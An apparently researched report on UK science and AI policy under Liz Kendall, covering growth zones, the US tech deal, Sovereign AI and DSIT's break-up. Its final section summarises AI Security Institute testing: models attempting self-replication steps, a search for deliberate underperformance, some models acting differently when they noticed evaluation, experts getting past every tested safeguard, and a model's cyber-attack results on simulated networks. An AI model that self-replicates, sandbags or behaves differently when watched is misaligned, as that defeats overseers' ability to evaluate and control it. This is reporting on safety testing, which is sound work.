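# The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under Liz Kendall, September 2025 to July 2026

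## The department, its ministers and the plan Kendall inherited

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the British government's policy on science, digital technology and artificial intelligence from February 2023 until July 2026. Liz Kendall, a Labour MP, led it for its last ten months. Under her, it promoted the building of data centres, worked on a technology agreement with the United States, launched a unit to invest in British AI companies and tested the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Labour had promised a law to bind the makers of those models, but no minister introduced one. On 20 July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister, Kendall left the government, and DSIT's work began to pass to other departments.

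Much of this policy concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. It also concerns compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. In Britain, the King's Speech opens each session of Parliament. Ministers write it, and the monarch reads it out to announce the laws the government intends to propose. Select committees are cross-party groups of MPs, most of which monitor a single department. They question ministers and publish reports but cannot block a policy. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, chaired the committee that monitored DSIT.

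Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, created the department to give science and technology their own seat in Cabinet. Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that Sunak wanted Britain to be a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. Labour enlarged the department. In 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's first technology secretary, took over the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, and the Incubator for AI, which makes AI tools for the public sector. Both came from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, as Saskia Koopman (2026) reported in *'Phenomenal waste of time'*. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, added public-sector cyber-security in June 2025 in *Machinery of Government*, a statement to Parliament.

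AI was therefore only one of DSIT's many responsibilities. The department was responsible for UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and shared oversight of the online safety regulator with the culture department. It also funded the Met Office, the national weather service. DSIT minister Ian Murray (2026) put capital spending on the Met Office at £146 million in 2024–25 in a parliamentary answer, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

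Kendall moved from Work and Pensions to DSIT in the September 2025 reshuffle, succeeding Kyle. Kyle went to Business and Trade, replacing Jonathan Reynolds, who became chief whip. The two ministers under Kendall relevant to AI were Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI and online safety, and Lord (Patrick) Vallance, the science minister.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Kendall took over a programme that other people had designed. Kyle had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to work out how Britain could use AI to grow its economy. In January 2025 Starmer published Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan and committed the government to its 50 recommendations. He promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy, according to City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026).

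The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* has three strands. The first covers the foundations of AI, which are compute, data, skilled people and regulation. In its response to the plan, the government committed to increasing publicly controlled compute at least 20-fold by 2030. This strand also includes AI growth zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and electricity. The second strand is adoption. Public bodies should try out AI products quickly, expand the ones that work and encourage companies to do the same. The third strand is "homegrown" AI, which led to the Sovereign AI unit.

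The plan's advice on regulation was mostly about removing obstacles. Clifford wanted regulators to report on how they had helped AI-driven growth. If the reports showed that they were holding innovation back, the government should consider moving their powers to a central body with "higher risk tolerance", a phrase quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The plan proposed a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which some rules are relaxed so that companies can test new products. It also called for reform of the copyright rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of works, to make Britain at least as competitive as the European Union.

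A year later the government announced that it had met 38 of the 50. The figure comes from DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report of 29 January, and from a public dashboard. By DSIT's wording, the government had "met our commitments" against those 38 actions. The yardstick was thus what ministers had promised to do, not what had changed in the economy as a result. The government also marked its own work, since the dashboard came from a data science team in the prime minister's office, according to The Stack in *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

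In *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), the trade association techUK saw the most progress in planning compute, designating growth zones, starting skills programmes and setting up new institutions, which are mostly first steps. DSIT listed taking the zones "from designation to delivery" among the jobs still to do. Some of the 38 actions rated "met" had gone much further. For example, AI was assisting with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service, or 2.4 million scans.

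Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, attacked the whole exercise in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*. Li argued that dashboards track money allocated and programmes launched but don't show whether Britain's growth is changing. That is a hard test to meet after twelve months, and Li offered no figures of his own. But the government's research on adoption, published the same week, was consistent with his argument. TechUK summarised the findings as showing cautious, uneven uptake, concentrated in narrow, off-the-shelf uses.

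Progress was most visibly slow on regulation, where the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the recommendations as met. DSIT had asked for evidence on its main sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, but had not opened it. Another law firm, CMS, concluded from the dashboard that work on text and data mining had not begun (*UK AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2026). Lewis Silkin thought the delay was partly excusable because the EU was revising its own approach and Britain had no fixed target to match.

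Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that Kendall had written to 19 regulators on 28 January 2026, asking each to publish a plan by May for enabling safe AI innovation and to report every year on how its approach had helped growth. In June she was still promising to legislate for the sandbox in a Regulating for Growth Bill.

### Winning on adoption

Kendall gave her first speech on AI as technology secretary almost five months into the job, on the day she wrote to the regulators. In *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026), she told a business audience that Britain "shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on the number or size of its data centres. She said Britain could instead win the race to adopt AI, and that the goal was to be the fastest adopter in the G7.

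Kendall, who had studied history at university, argued from history that the countries that gained most from earlier general-purpose technologies were those that spread them most widely through the economy, as well as those that invented them, because wide use creates demand for further invention. She said public money should then go where Britain was already strong, such as life sciences and financial services. She compared this to the funding of Olympic sport, in which Britain won one gold medal in 1996, concentrated its money on its best sports, and came second in the medal table twenty years later.

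In the speech, Kendall said AI was too important for Britain to depend entirely on other countries for it, above all in defence, finance and healthcare. She lowered the ambition of matching the superpowers in scale but kept the narrower aim of having some capability under British control. She did not say how much of that capability a country can have with far less compute.

She was also more frank about jobs than ministers promoting AI usually are, saying "Some jobs will go." A new Future of Work Unit in DSIT would study how AI affects employment and draw up practical help together with the Treasury and the departments for business, education, and work and pensions. A panel of experts would guide the unit, with seats for the CBI, which represents employers, and the TUC, the federation of trade unions.

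Alongside the unit, Kendall raised the government's target for teaching AI skills by 2030 from 7.5 million workers to 10 million, almost a third of the workforce. At least 2 million of them were to be in small and medium-sized businesses. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Barclays were partners in the scheme. The scheme had delivered 1.7 million courses by April 2026, according to Kendall (2026) in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*. One person can take several courses, so this figure does not show how far the government had got towards 10 million people.

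Li doubted that training was the right way to increase adoption. He argued that large-scale use of AI looks reckless to British firms because they cannot tell who is liable when a system fails or how to check that it is safe, and that this, rather than a lack of skilled staff, holds them back. If he is right, the unfinished work on regulation mattered more to Kendall's adoption goal than the courses did. Kendall accepted part of his argument. In her June speech she offered businesses more than £200 million to help them adopt AI, made trust in AI tools central to her case, and offered support to the companies that test them.

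### The break-up of July 2026

Before Burnham took office, there were reports that he meant to close DSIT. On Saturday 18 July, techUK and the Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, published an open letter calling the idea "the wrong change at the wrong time" (The Stack, 2026). Burnham became prime minister on Monday 20 July. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), first published that day, lists Kendall, Kyle and Vallance among the departures.

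Ministers explained the new arrangement in a fact sheet of 22 July, the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, and then in a letter to Onwurah's committee. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) describes the letter. Together, the fact sheet and the letter divide DSIT's main functions as follows.

| New home | Minister in charge | Functions |
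|---|---|---|
| Cabinet Office and the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Louise Haigh | AI strategy, the AI Security Institute (AISI), AI adoption in the civil service |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Jonathan Reynolds | Science and innovation, AI investment and infrastructure, semiconductors, quantum technology, robotics |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Lisa Nandy | Online safety, the Government Digital Service, cyber-security, broadband, digital skills |

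Narayan gained from the change, becoming minister for AI with the right to attend Cabinet, though not as a full member. He held the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Vallance soon had a role again, chairing an AI Taskforce that was to drive the government's overall strategy.

The official reason for the break-up was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" but the foundation of all of it, so the work belonged where it could have the most direct effect. On this reasoning, the business department could support an invention from the laboratory to the growing company, and AI strategy would benefit from being close to the prime minister. DSIT had also drawn criticism. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes Gavin Freeguard, formerly of the Institute for Government, on the department's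 low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress.

In another account circulating in Whitehall, Koopman's sources said that the decision had begun inside the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told her that officials there had resented losing the digital teams in 2024. This fits only part of what happened, because the Cabinet Office gained AISI and AI strategy, but the Government Digital Service, the best known of the teams it had lost, went to the culture department.

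Dunlop, writing for the Institute for Government, called the change a mistake. She conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to persuade other departments, but said it had just got through the upheaval of being set up and its staff would now have to start again. She wrote that reorganisations of this kind can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost working time is included, though that figure is not an estimate for this one. Her more specific objection was that DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital services, whereas the new AI minister works across two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service or the Incubator for AI.

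Ball had a similar worry about that service. He wrote that its early successes depended on the Cabinet Office's power to overrule reluctant departments, and the culture department has little such power. Dunlop is less positive about those years, recalling that the service struggled to change other departments even from the centre of government. On either account, the move to a weaker department is hard to defend as a way to spread AI through public services.

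Nick Hillman (2026), who runs the Higher Education Policy Institute, took a calmer view in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*. He disliked the disruption, but noted that science had done fairly well in the business department from 2009 to 2023, since a big department has influence in Cabinet. He argued that structure matters less than whether ministers are competent and have influence with the prime minister and the Treasury. Some early opponents changed their minds within days. Adam Tickell, vice-chancellor of the University of Birmingham, had feared that universities would be "a small cog" in a large department, but was soon "enthusiastic about the future". Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) attributed such changes of heart partly to universities falling into line with their new funders.

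Hillman's precedent is a good guide for research funding, which moved as a whole, but less useful for AI policy, which was split. By Hillman's test, much now depended on Narayan, who had a place in Cabinet but no department of his own. Ball found it unclear how much of AI policy Narayan would oversee from day to day.

The details took most of the summer to emerge. On 6 August Tevye Markson (2026) reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Onwurah had written to Haigh, Reynolds and Nandy, asking them to confirm by 21 August which teams were going where. She saw merit in spreading technology policy across government, but feared that the policy would fragment and become a lower priority. The ministers' answer was public by 10 September, more than seven weeks after the department's abolition. The government had yet to reassign a small number of policy areas and corporate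 functions, and expected to do so by the end of that month, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

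## AI growth zones, the US technology deal and the backing of British firms

Britain needed many more data centres, though Kendall did not want it to compete with the superpowers on how many it had. The government looked to private companies, many of them American, to build them, and AI growth zones were meant to make building easier. In September 2025 ministers also signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement with the United States to cooperate on AI and other technologies. By the spring of 2026 that deal was in trouble, and Kendall was arguing that Britain depended too much on foreign suppliers and should spend public money on British ones.

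### How an AI growth zone works

Councils, mayors, data centre developers and energy firms can apply for a zone at any time. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025), guidance that predates Kendall's arrival, sets out the entry rules. Applicants must show that their site will have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030, enough water to match, and at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028. As proof of power, they need either a letter from the grid operator confirming a connection or a credible plan to generate electricity on the site. They also need letters of support from the local authority, and either planning permission or a realistic plan to get it by 2028.

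The guidance warned that the government's ability to speed up grid connections was "extremely limited". A site that needed ministers to bring its connection date forward by several years was unlikely to succeed, so at that stage the scheme mostly rewarded places that already had power.

Kendall's department offered growth zones more support in November 2025, in the UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025). *Delivering AI Growth Zones* described slow grid connections as the "single biggest blocker" and promised to cut the wait by up to five years. Large users of electricity have to queue for a connection, and speculative projects take up many of the places. Growth zones would now get priority for the capacity freed when one of these projects drops out. The grid operator could also reserve capacity for a zone at a particular connection point. Ministers were still exploring whether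 to let developers build their own high-voltage lines and substations.

The electricity discount depends on where the zone is. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the grid can carry south, and managing the surplus costs money. A data centre in Scotland can use that power locally, and the government would pass the saving on to it. The discount would start in April 2027, if Parliament legislated in time, and would be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The government estimated that a 500-megawatt data centre would save up to £80 million a year. At the Scottish rate, a centre would save that much by running at about three-quarters of full power all year.

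The planning changes apply only in England. Planning authorities there would give growth zones "significant weight", a £4.5 million team of specialists would advise them, and ministers could take over stalled applications. For 25 years, English councils would also keep all the growth in business rates (the tax on commercial property) from a zone, which the government estimated at £5 million to £10 million per site each year. Scotland and Wales run their own planning systems, so the government could only promise to work with the devolved administrations on sites there.

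Ministers had named five zones by July 2026. Only the North East received the whole package.

| Zone | Electricity discount from 2027 | English planning and business-rate changes | Up to £5m for local AI adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham, Oxfordshire | No | Yes | Yes |
| North East England | Up to £14/MWh | Yes | Yes |
| Anglesey, North Wales | No | No | Yes |
| South Wales, from Newport to Bridgend | No | No | Yes |
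| Lanarkshire, Scotland | Up to £24/MWh | No | Yes |

Each area gets an initial £5 million to spend on helping local businesses use AI, on research and on start-ups. This is much less than a data centre costs, but it is the only part of the offer aimed directly at Kendall's goal of faster adoption.

### What companies had built

In her Bloomberg speech of 28 January 2026, Kendall said that four zones would create more than 10,000 jobs and generate £100 billion of investment. The next day DSIT gave the figures as five zones, more than 15,000 jobs and £28.2 billion. The fifth zone was Lanarkshire, which the government designated that day. The £100 billion first appeared in the November paper as the most that the whole package might attract in future, whereas the £28.2 billion was what companies had committed to the zones already named. In a parliamentary answer in May, reproduced in Parallel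 Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd still put the total at just over £28 billion.

Lanarkshire illustrates the gap between a commitment and a working data centre. A British company is responsible for the site, according to the UK Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone Designation and Delivery Update* (2026). The site had a data centre before it became a growth zone. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* describes a £300 million financing package, agreed after Burnham took office, to expand that building and construct a second. This is progress, but it equals about 1% of the investment reported for the five zones combined. The electricity discount, the most valuable benefit of Lanarkshire's growth zone status, cannot begin before April 2027.

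Dods found similarly mixed progress elsewhere. South Wales had secured its first announced commercial commitment to take capacity, while an August 2026 analysis of planning data found patchy activity across the zones. The job forecasts are harder to assess. When asked to split its forecast between construction, permanent and indirect jobs, the government replied that it had made no specific assumptions about what the indirect jobs would be or where. A proposed £10 billion campus in Northumberland would employ only 400 people full-time on site. The government had announced the programme only in January 2025, and the August analysis described it as still at an early stage. But Dods pointed out that nobody could yet tell how much of the investment would have come without the zones.

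By the autumn the zones were Narayan's responsibility, though the government had not confirmed which department would house the unit that delivers them. *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance* (Carbonez, 2026) reported that local opposition was growing. The growth minister replied that building would continue because data centres were "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* (Alexander, 2026) mapped the industry and concluded that much of the existing capacity was unused. That weakens the claim of a general shortage, although older data centres often lack the power and cooling that AI chips need.

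### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The UK and US governments signed the technology deal at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. The deal's text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, covers AI, nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments in it.

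The UK and US governments planned joint AI research programmes in areas such as precision medicine and fusion, with shared computing time for researchers. NASA and the UK Space Agency would develop AI models for space exploration. Both governments would support "pro-innovation" AI policy and promote exports of each other's chips, data centres and models.

Under the main clause on AI security, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI, would work towards better ways of measuring AI models, improve their understanding of what the most advanced ones can do, and exchange staff. The clause gives neither body any power to make a company hand over a model for testing.

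The memorandum is not legally binding. In almost every clause the governments only "intend" to do something, and it commits neither of them to spend money. Either can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The most important condition is that the memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement that the two countries had reached in May 2025. Cooperation on AI therefore depended on talks about goods such as beef and steel.

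American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, mostly in AI infrastructure. None of that money is in the memorandum, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) pointed out within days. Microsoft pledged £22 billion and Google £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. Nvidia said it would deploy 120,000 of its advanced AI chips in Britain, and OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a supercomputing project with the data centre company Nscale (The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*). The companies could go ahead with these plans or change them regardless of what the two governments did.

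Computer Weekly's *Deconstructing the UK-US Tech Prosperity 'Deal'* accused the government of selling out British talent to large American companies. IT Pro's *It's a strikingly unequal partnership* judged that the United States gained more from the deal than Britain, but saw significant benefits for some British businesses.

### Suspended talks and abandoned projects

The United States suspended the deal on 16 December 2025, three months after signing it. American officials objected to Britain's online safety rules, its food standards and its digital services tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. TechInformed linked the suspension to the deal's condition about progress on trade. British ministers wanted to resume talks quickly but insisted that digital rules and the tax were not negotiable, according to ARY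 News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*.

Talks had restarted by February 2026 but stalled on the digital services tax and online safety (Kirkwood, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026). Days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump's officials that he would not target American technology companies (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026). American pressure continued after Kendall left, and in August the Trump administration said its threat of 100% tariffs over digital taxes was "not a bluff". Burnham's government then signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). In late October Kirkwood described the deal's revival as partial and its future as uncertain.

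Separately, the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September 2026 (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

Two of the best-known company projects also ran into trouble. OpenAI pulled out in April 2026, and in October Kirkwood still counted its investment among the abandoned pledges. That same month Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a £2 billion data centre that Nscale was building in Loughton, Essex. The companies had presented it as Britain's largest AI supercomputer, with Microsoft as its main tenant. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), Microsoft gave no reason, but the site was still waiting for a grid connection and might not get one until the 2030s. Loughton is not in a growth zone, so the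 site did not qualify for the priority that zones get in the connection queue. The data centre was only part of Microsoft's pledge, and its loss does not mean that the other £20 billion has gone.

On 20 November, Trump made a new threat, telling reporters that he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He gave no details and had not discussed the idea with his staff (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers*). His own government had said in the memorandum that it intended to work with Britain on building AI infrastructure.

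### Kendall's case for British suppliers

Kendall argued for greater independence in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, on 28 April 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI's withdrawal. She said that five companies, which she did not name, controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*).

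Kendall defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities", a narrower meaning than that used by some countries, which she said take it to mean owning everything from power stations to applications. Britain would keep buying the best foreign technology and welcoming foreign investment, but it would also try to become so good at a few things that other countries could not do without it. The UK government's press release for the speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, described these as strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out".

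This required more support for British AI companies and closer work with "middle powers", advanced economies less powerful than the United States or China. Kendall mentioned existing partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and proposed that such countries invest together where they shared an advantage. Her model was a group of 13 countries that already cooperated on quantum technology. The only sum she attached to these partnerships was £6 million for a quantum project with Germany, and she did not offer a joint AI fund. She also said that Britain remained committed to the Tech Prosperity Deal.

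In June Kyle suggested a technology partnership with the EU similar to the American one, according to Martuscelli (2026) in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*. By November there were proposals for a UK–EU digital partnership covering AI and cyber-security, which industry welcomed, according to Shepherd (2026) in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*.

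### Sovereign AI and the AI Hardware Plan

In April 2026, Kendall launched Sovereign AI, a government unit with £500 million to invest in British AI companies. James Wise of the venture capital firm Balderton Capital chairs it, and Kendall promised it "maximum autonomy" so it could decide as fast as a private investor. A company it supports can also get free time on Britain's largest public supercomputers, visa decisions within one working day, and up to ten free visas for research staff. The unit can introduce the company to the British Business Bank, a state-owned investor, for later funding, and to government departments as possible customers.

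Its first investments were in Callosum, which develops AI infrastructure, and Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, formerly a leading scientist at DeepMind. By June it had also invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs.

Kendall next turned to chips with her AI Hardware Plan, which came out on 8 June. She explained it the following day (Kendall, in *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*) and valued it at £1.1 billion. That is correct only if the money for new chips is part of the supercomputer's budget, as her wording implies.

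| Part of the plan | Cost | What the sum includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip invention and early development | £120m | £20m for a laboratory near Cambridge where companies test new chips |
| Skills | £80m | PhD-level study and student bursaries |
| Supercomputer with a mix of chip types | £750m | £400m for inference chips |
| Investment in a private fund for British AI hardware | £150m | – |
| **Total** | **£1,100m** | |

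Inference chips run finished AI models rather than train new ones. The total already includes the £400 million for these chips. Kendall also gave the laboratory's budget as £70 million, but £50 million of that came from a programme she had announced in April.

In January Kendall said the government had committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. In June she gave the same figure for the mixed-chip supercomputer, without saying where it would be or whether it was a separate project. If they are the same project, the plan contains at most £350 million of new money.

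The plan's most unusual element is a £150 million advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy chips that don't yet exist if they meet a set standard. A chip start-up has to spend heavily on design and prototypes before it can sell anything, and the promise lets it show worried investors that it will have a customer. If the chip fails to meet the standard, the company and its investors bear the loss. Once the best designs have reached the market, the government will spend another £250 million on them. Kendall did not give the standard or the price in her speech, and the scheme's success depends heavily on both. A very high standard would not reassure investors, but a low one would have taxpayers buying poor chips.

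### Can Britain buy leverage?

Kendall's strategy does not require Britain to match American spending. Cambridge-based Arm designs the processors in almost every smartphone without running vast data centres. New kinds of AI chip may offer a similar opening, because different AI tasks increasingly need different hardware. Fairly small sums matter at this stage. Two British chip start-ups, Fractile and Olix, had each just raised $220 million, so government orders worth £400 million would be significant for either. The government can also offer supercomputer time and quick visas, which private investors cannot easily provide.

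One argument against Kendall's plan is that Sovereign AI's fund is small. Microsoft's pledge to Britain was 44 times its size, and Ineffable's first funding round, at $1.1 billion, was also larger. Ownership is a harder problem. SoftBank, a Japanese company, bought Arm in 2016, and Isomorphic Labs began as a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. A successful company brings Britain jobs and tax revenue whoever owns it, but the government gains little bargaining power if it has no say over what the company sells and to whom. Kendall's plan could well help several chip companies survive until they find customers, but to gain bargaining power Britain would need another company like Arm and some control over it.

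The strategy may conflict with reliance on American companies in some parts of the industry, but in chips the two are compatible. American data centres are potential customers for British hardware, and the British company Oriole was already working with the American chipmaker AMD at the laboratory near Cambridge. The £150 million hardware investment goes into a fund run by Playground Global, an American firm that is opening an office in Britain. Foreign money and expertise may be the quickest way to build a British industry.

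The conflict is greater over data centres. Ministers argued that having them in Britain would protect sensitive data and make the country more resilient, and American companies can build them sooner and on a larger scale than British ones. But a data centre in Britain still depends on its owner and its main tenant, as Nscale found at Loughton. Alexander's mapping also showed that American technology giants were taking over the sector. The government decides which sites qualify as growth zones, so it could have used them to counter this. Its criteria cover power, water, land and local support, but give no preference to British owners or tenants.

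## How the AI Security Institute tested frontier models

Kendall told her RUSI audience that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was among the "genuinely world leading strengths" Britain could offer its allies. AISI tests frontier models for dangers to the public, if possible before their developers release them. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In a statement on the change, the government said AISI focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Other parts of DSIT dealt with bias and discrimination.

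Under Kendall, AISI was a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, a 9% cut before inflation. The department described this funding as enough to maintain current operations. AISI was also finding that recent models need much larger computing budgets to test properly, so the same tests were likely to cost more.

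The AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute had recruited them on lower salaries than private companies pay.

### From access to publication

No developer has to let AISI test its models. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, listed agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Canadian company Cohere and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Microsoft made an agreement in May 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

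To test a model, AISI gets remote access from the developer to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, sometimes before the model's public release. The developer may also let AISI switch off some safety filters, so that researchers can measure what the model can do even where the public version would refuse. AISI often cannot train the models further, so it may miss abilities that extra training would bring out.

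The simplest tests are questions and short exercises that software marks automatically. In biology and chemistry, AISI also asks models to write laboratory procedures and to advise on experiments that have gone wrong. In some studies, one group of volunteers attempts a task with an AI model and another group with only the internet. For cyber-security, AISI gives the model a simulated computer network to attack. To study loss of human control, it tests for abilities a model would need to escape supervision, such as copying itself to other computers or deliberately doing badly in a test. Specialists also try to get past each model's safeguards.

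AISI works with the developer to fix weaknesses in those safeguards. According to Beaumont, its 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse found dozens of weaknesses. AISI also briefs government officials and runs exercises with national security bodies, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes advice for businesses. AISI tells the public less. It names the model in some reports on single evaluations but keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret.

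### Two years of results

In December 2025 AISI released its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It draws on two years of research on more than 30 models, none of which AISI names in its results. In most tests each model attempted each task ten times.

| Test | Earlier result | Best results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% success (late 2023) | About 50% |
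| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts (2022) | 60% above them |

The biology questions were hard enough that experts scored only 38%. Whether a model helps untrained people is a better guide to misuse. In one AISI study, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. A non-expert would still have to do the laboratory work, though AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard practical tasks with a model's help.

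AISI thought the models were unlikely to manage the whole self-replication sequence in the real world. The self-replication score covers 11 separate, simplified tasks, and the models did best at the early ones, such as obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that were underperforming on purpose. It found no model that wrote about intending to do so, although a few noticed that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The search relied on what models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its reasoning.

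Safeguards had improved, but AISI found a way past those of every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, and other kinds of request were often much easier to get through. Protection depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably better protected.

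### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI had tested it before deployment. AISI's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, covers two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Until April 2025, no model could complete any exercises that AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

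These exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many. To test models on longer attacks, AISI uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

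Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computing that came before those systems, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking them. A later checkpoint of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six. A developer can therefore make a model markedly more dangerous, or more useful, without releasing a new one, so a single test before launch may soon be out of date.

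AISI's researchers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The ranges had no defenders, lacked many common security tools and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The figures may overstate how well the model would perform in the real world, but they may also understate its ability, because AISI expected better scores with more computing power.

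Three weeks later Kendall told the RUSI audience that Anthropic had announced a model able to discover new vulnerabilities, and that AISI had "tested and verified those claims". Her statement went slightly beyond the published evidence. AISI had confirmed that the model could find and exploit weaknesses on its own in exercises and simulated networks, but its report gave no results for previously unknown flaws in real software. Kendall used the episode to argue that other countries would want to work with Britain on AI security. She added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since shown similar abilities. AISI's tests supported this, as GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

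### Doubling every four months

Kendall said more broadly in the same speech that AI capabilities were "now doubling every 4 months instead of every 8". If the trend continued, she said, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours what took software engineers weeks.

In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber task the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. Its November 2025 estimate had been eight months. AISI published the February estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the scores of the best models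 at each date to calculate the doubling time.

The rounding changes the implied annual growth. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is 2.8 for eight months, 5.9 for 4.7 months and 8 for four months. Kendall may instead have been referring to the work of METR, an American research non-profit that measures software tasks in a similar way. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

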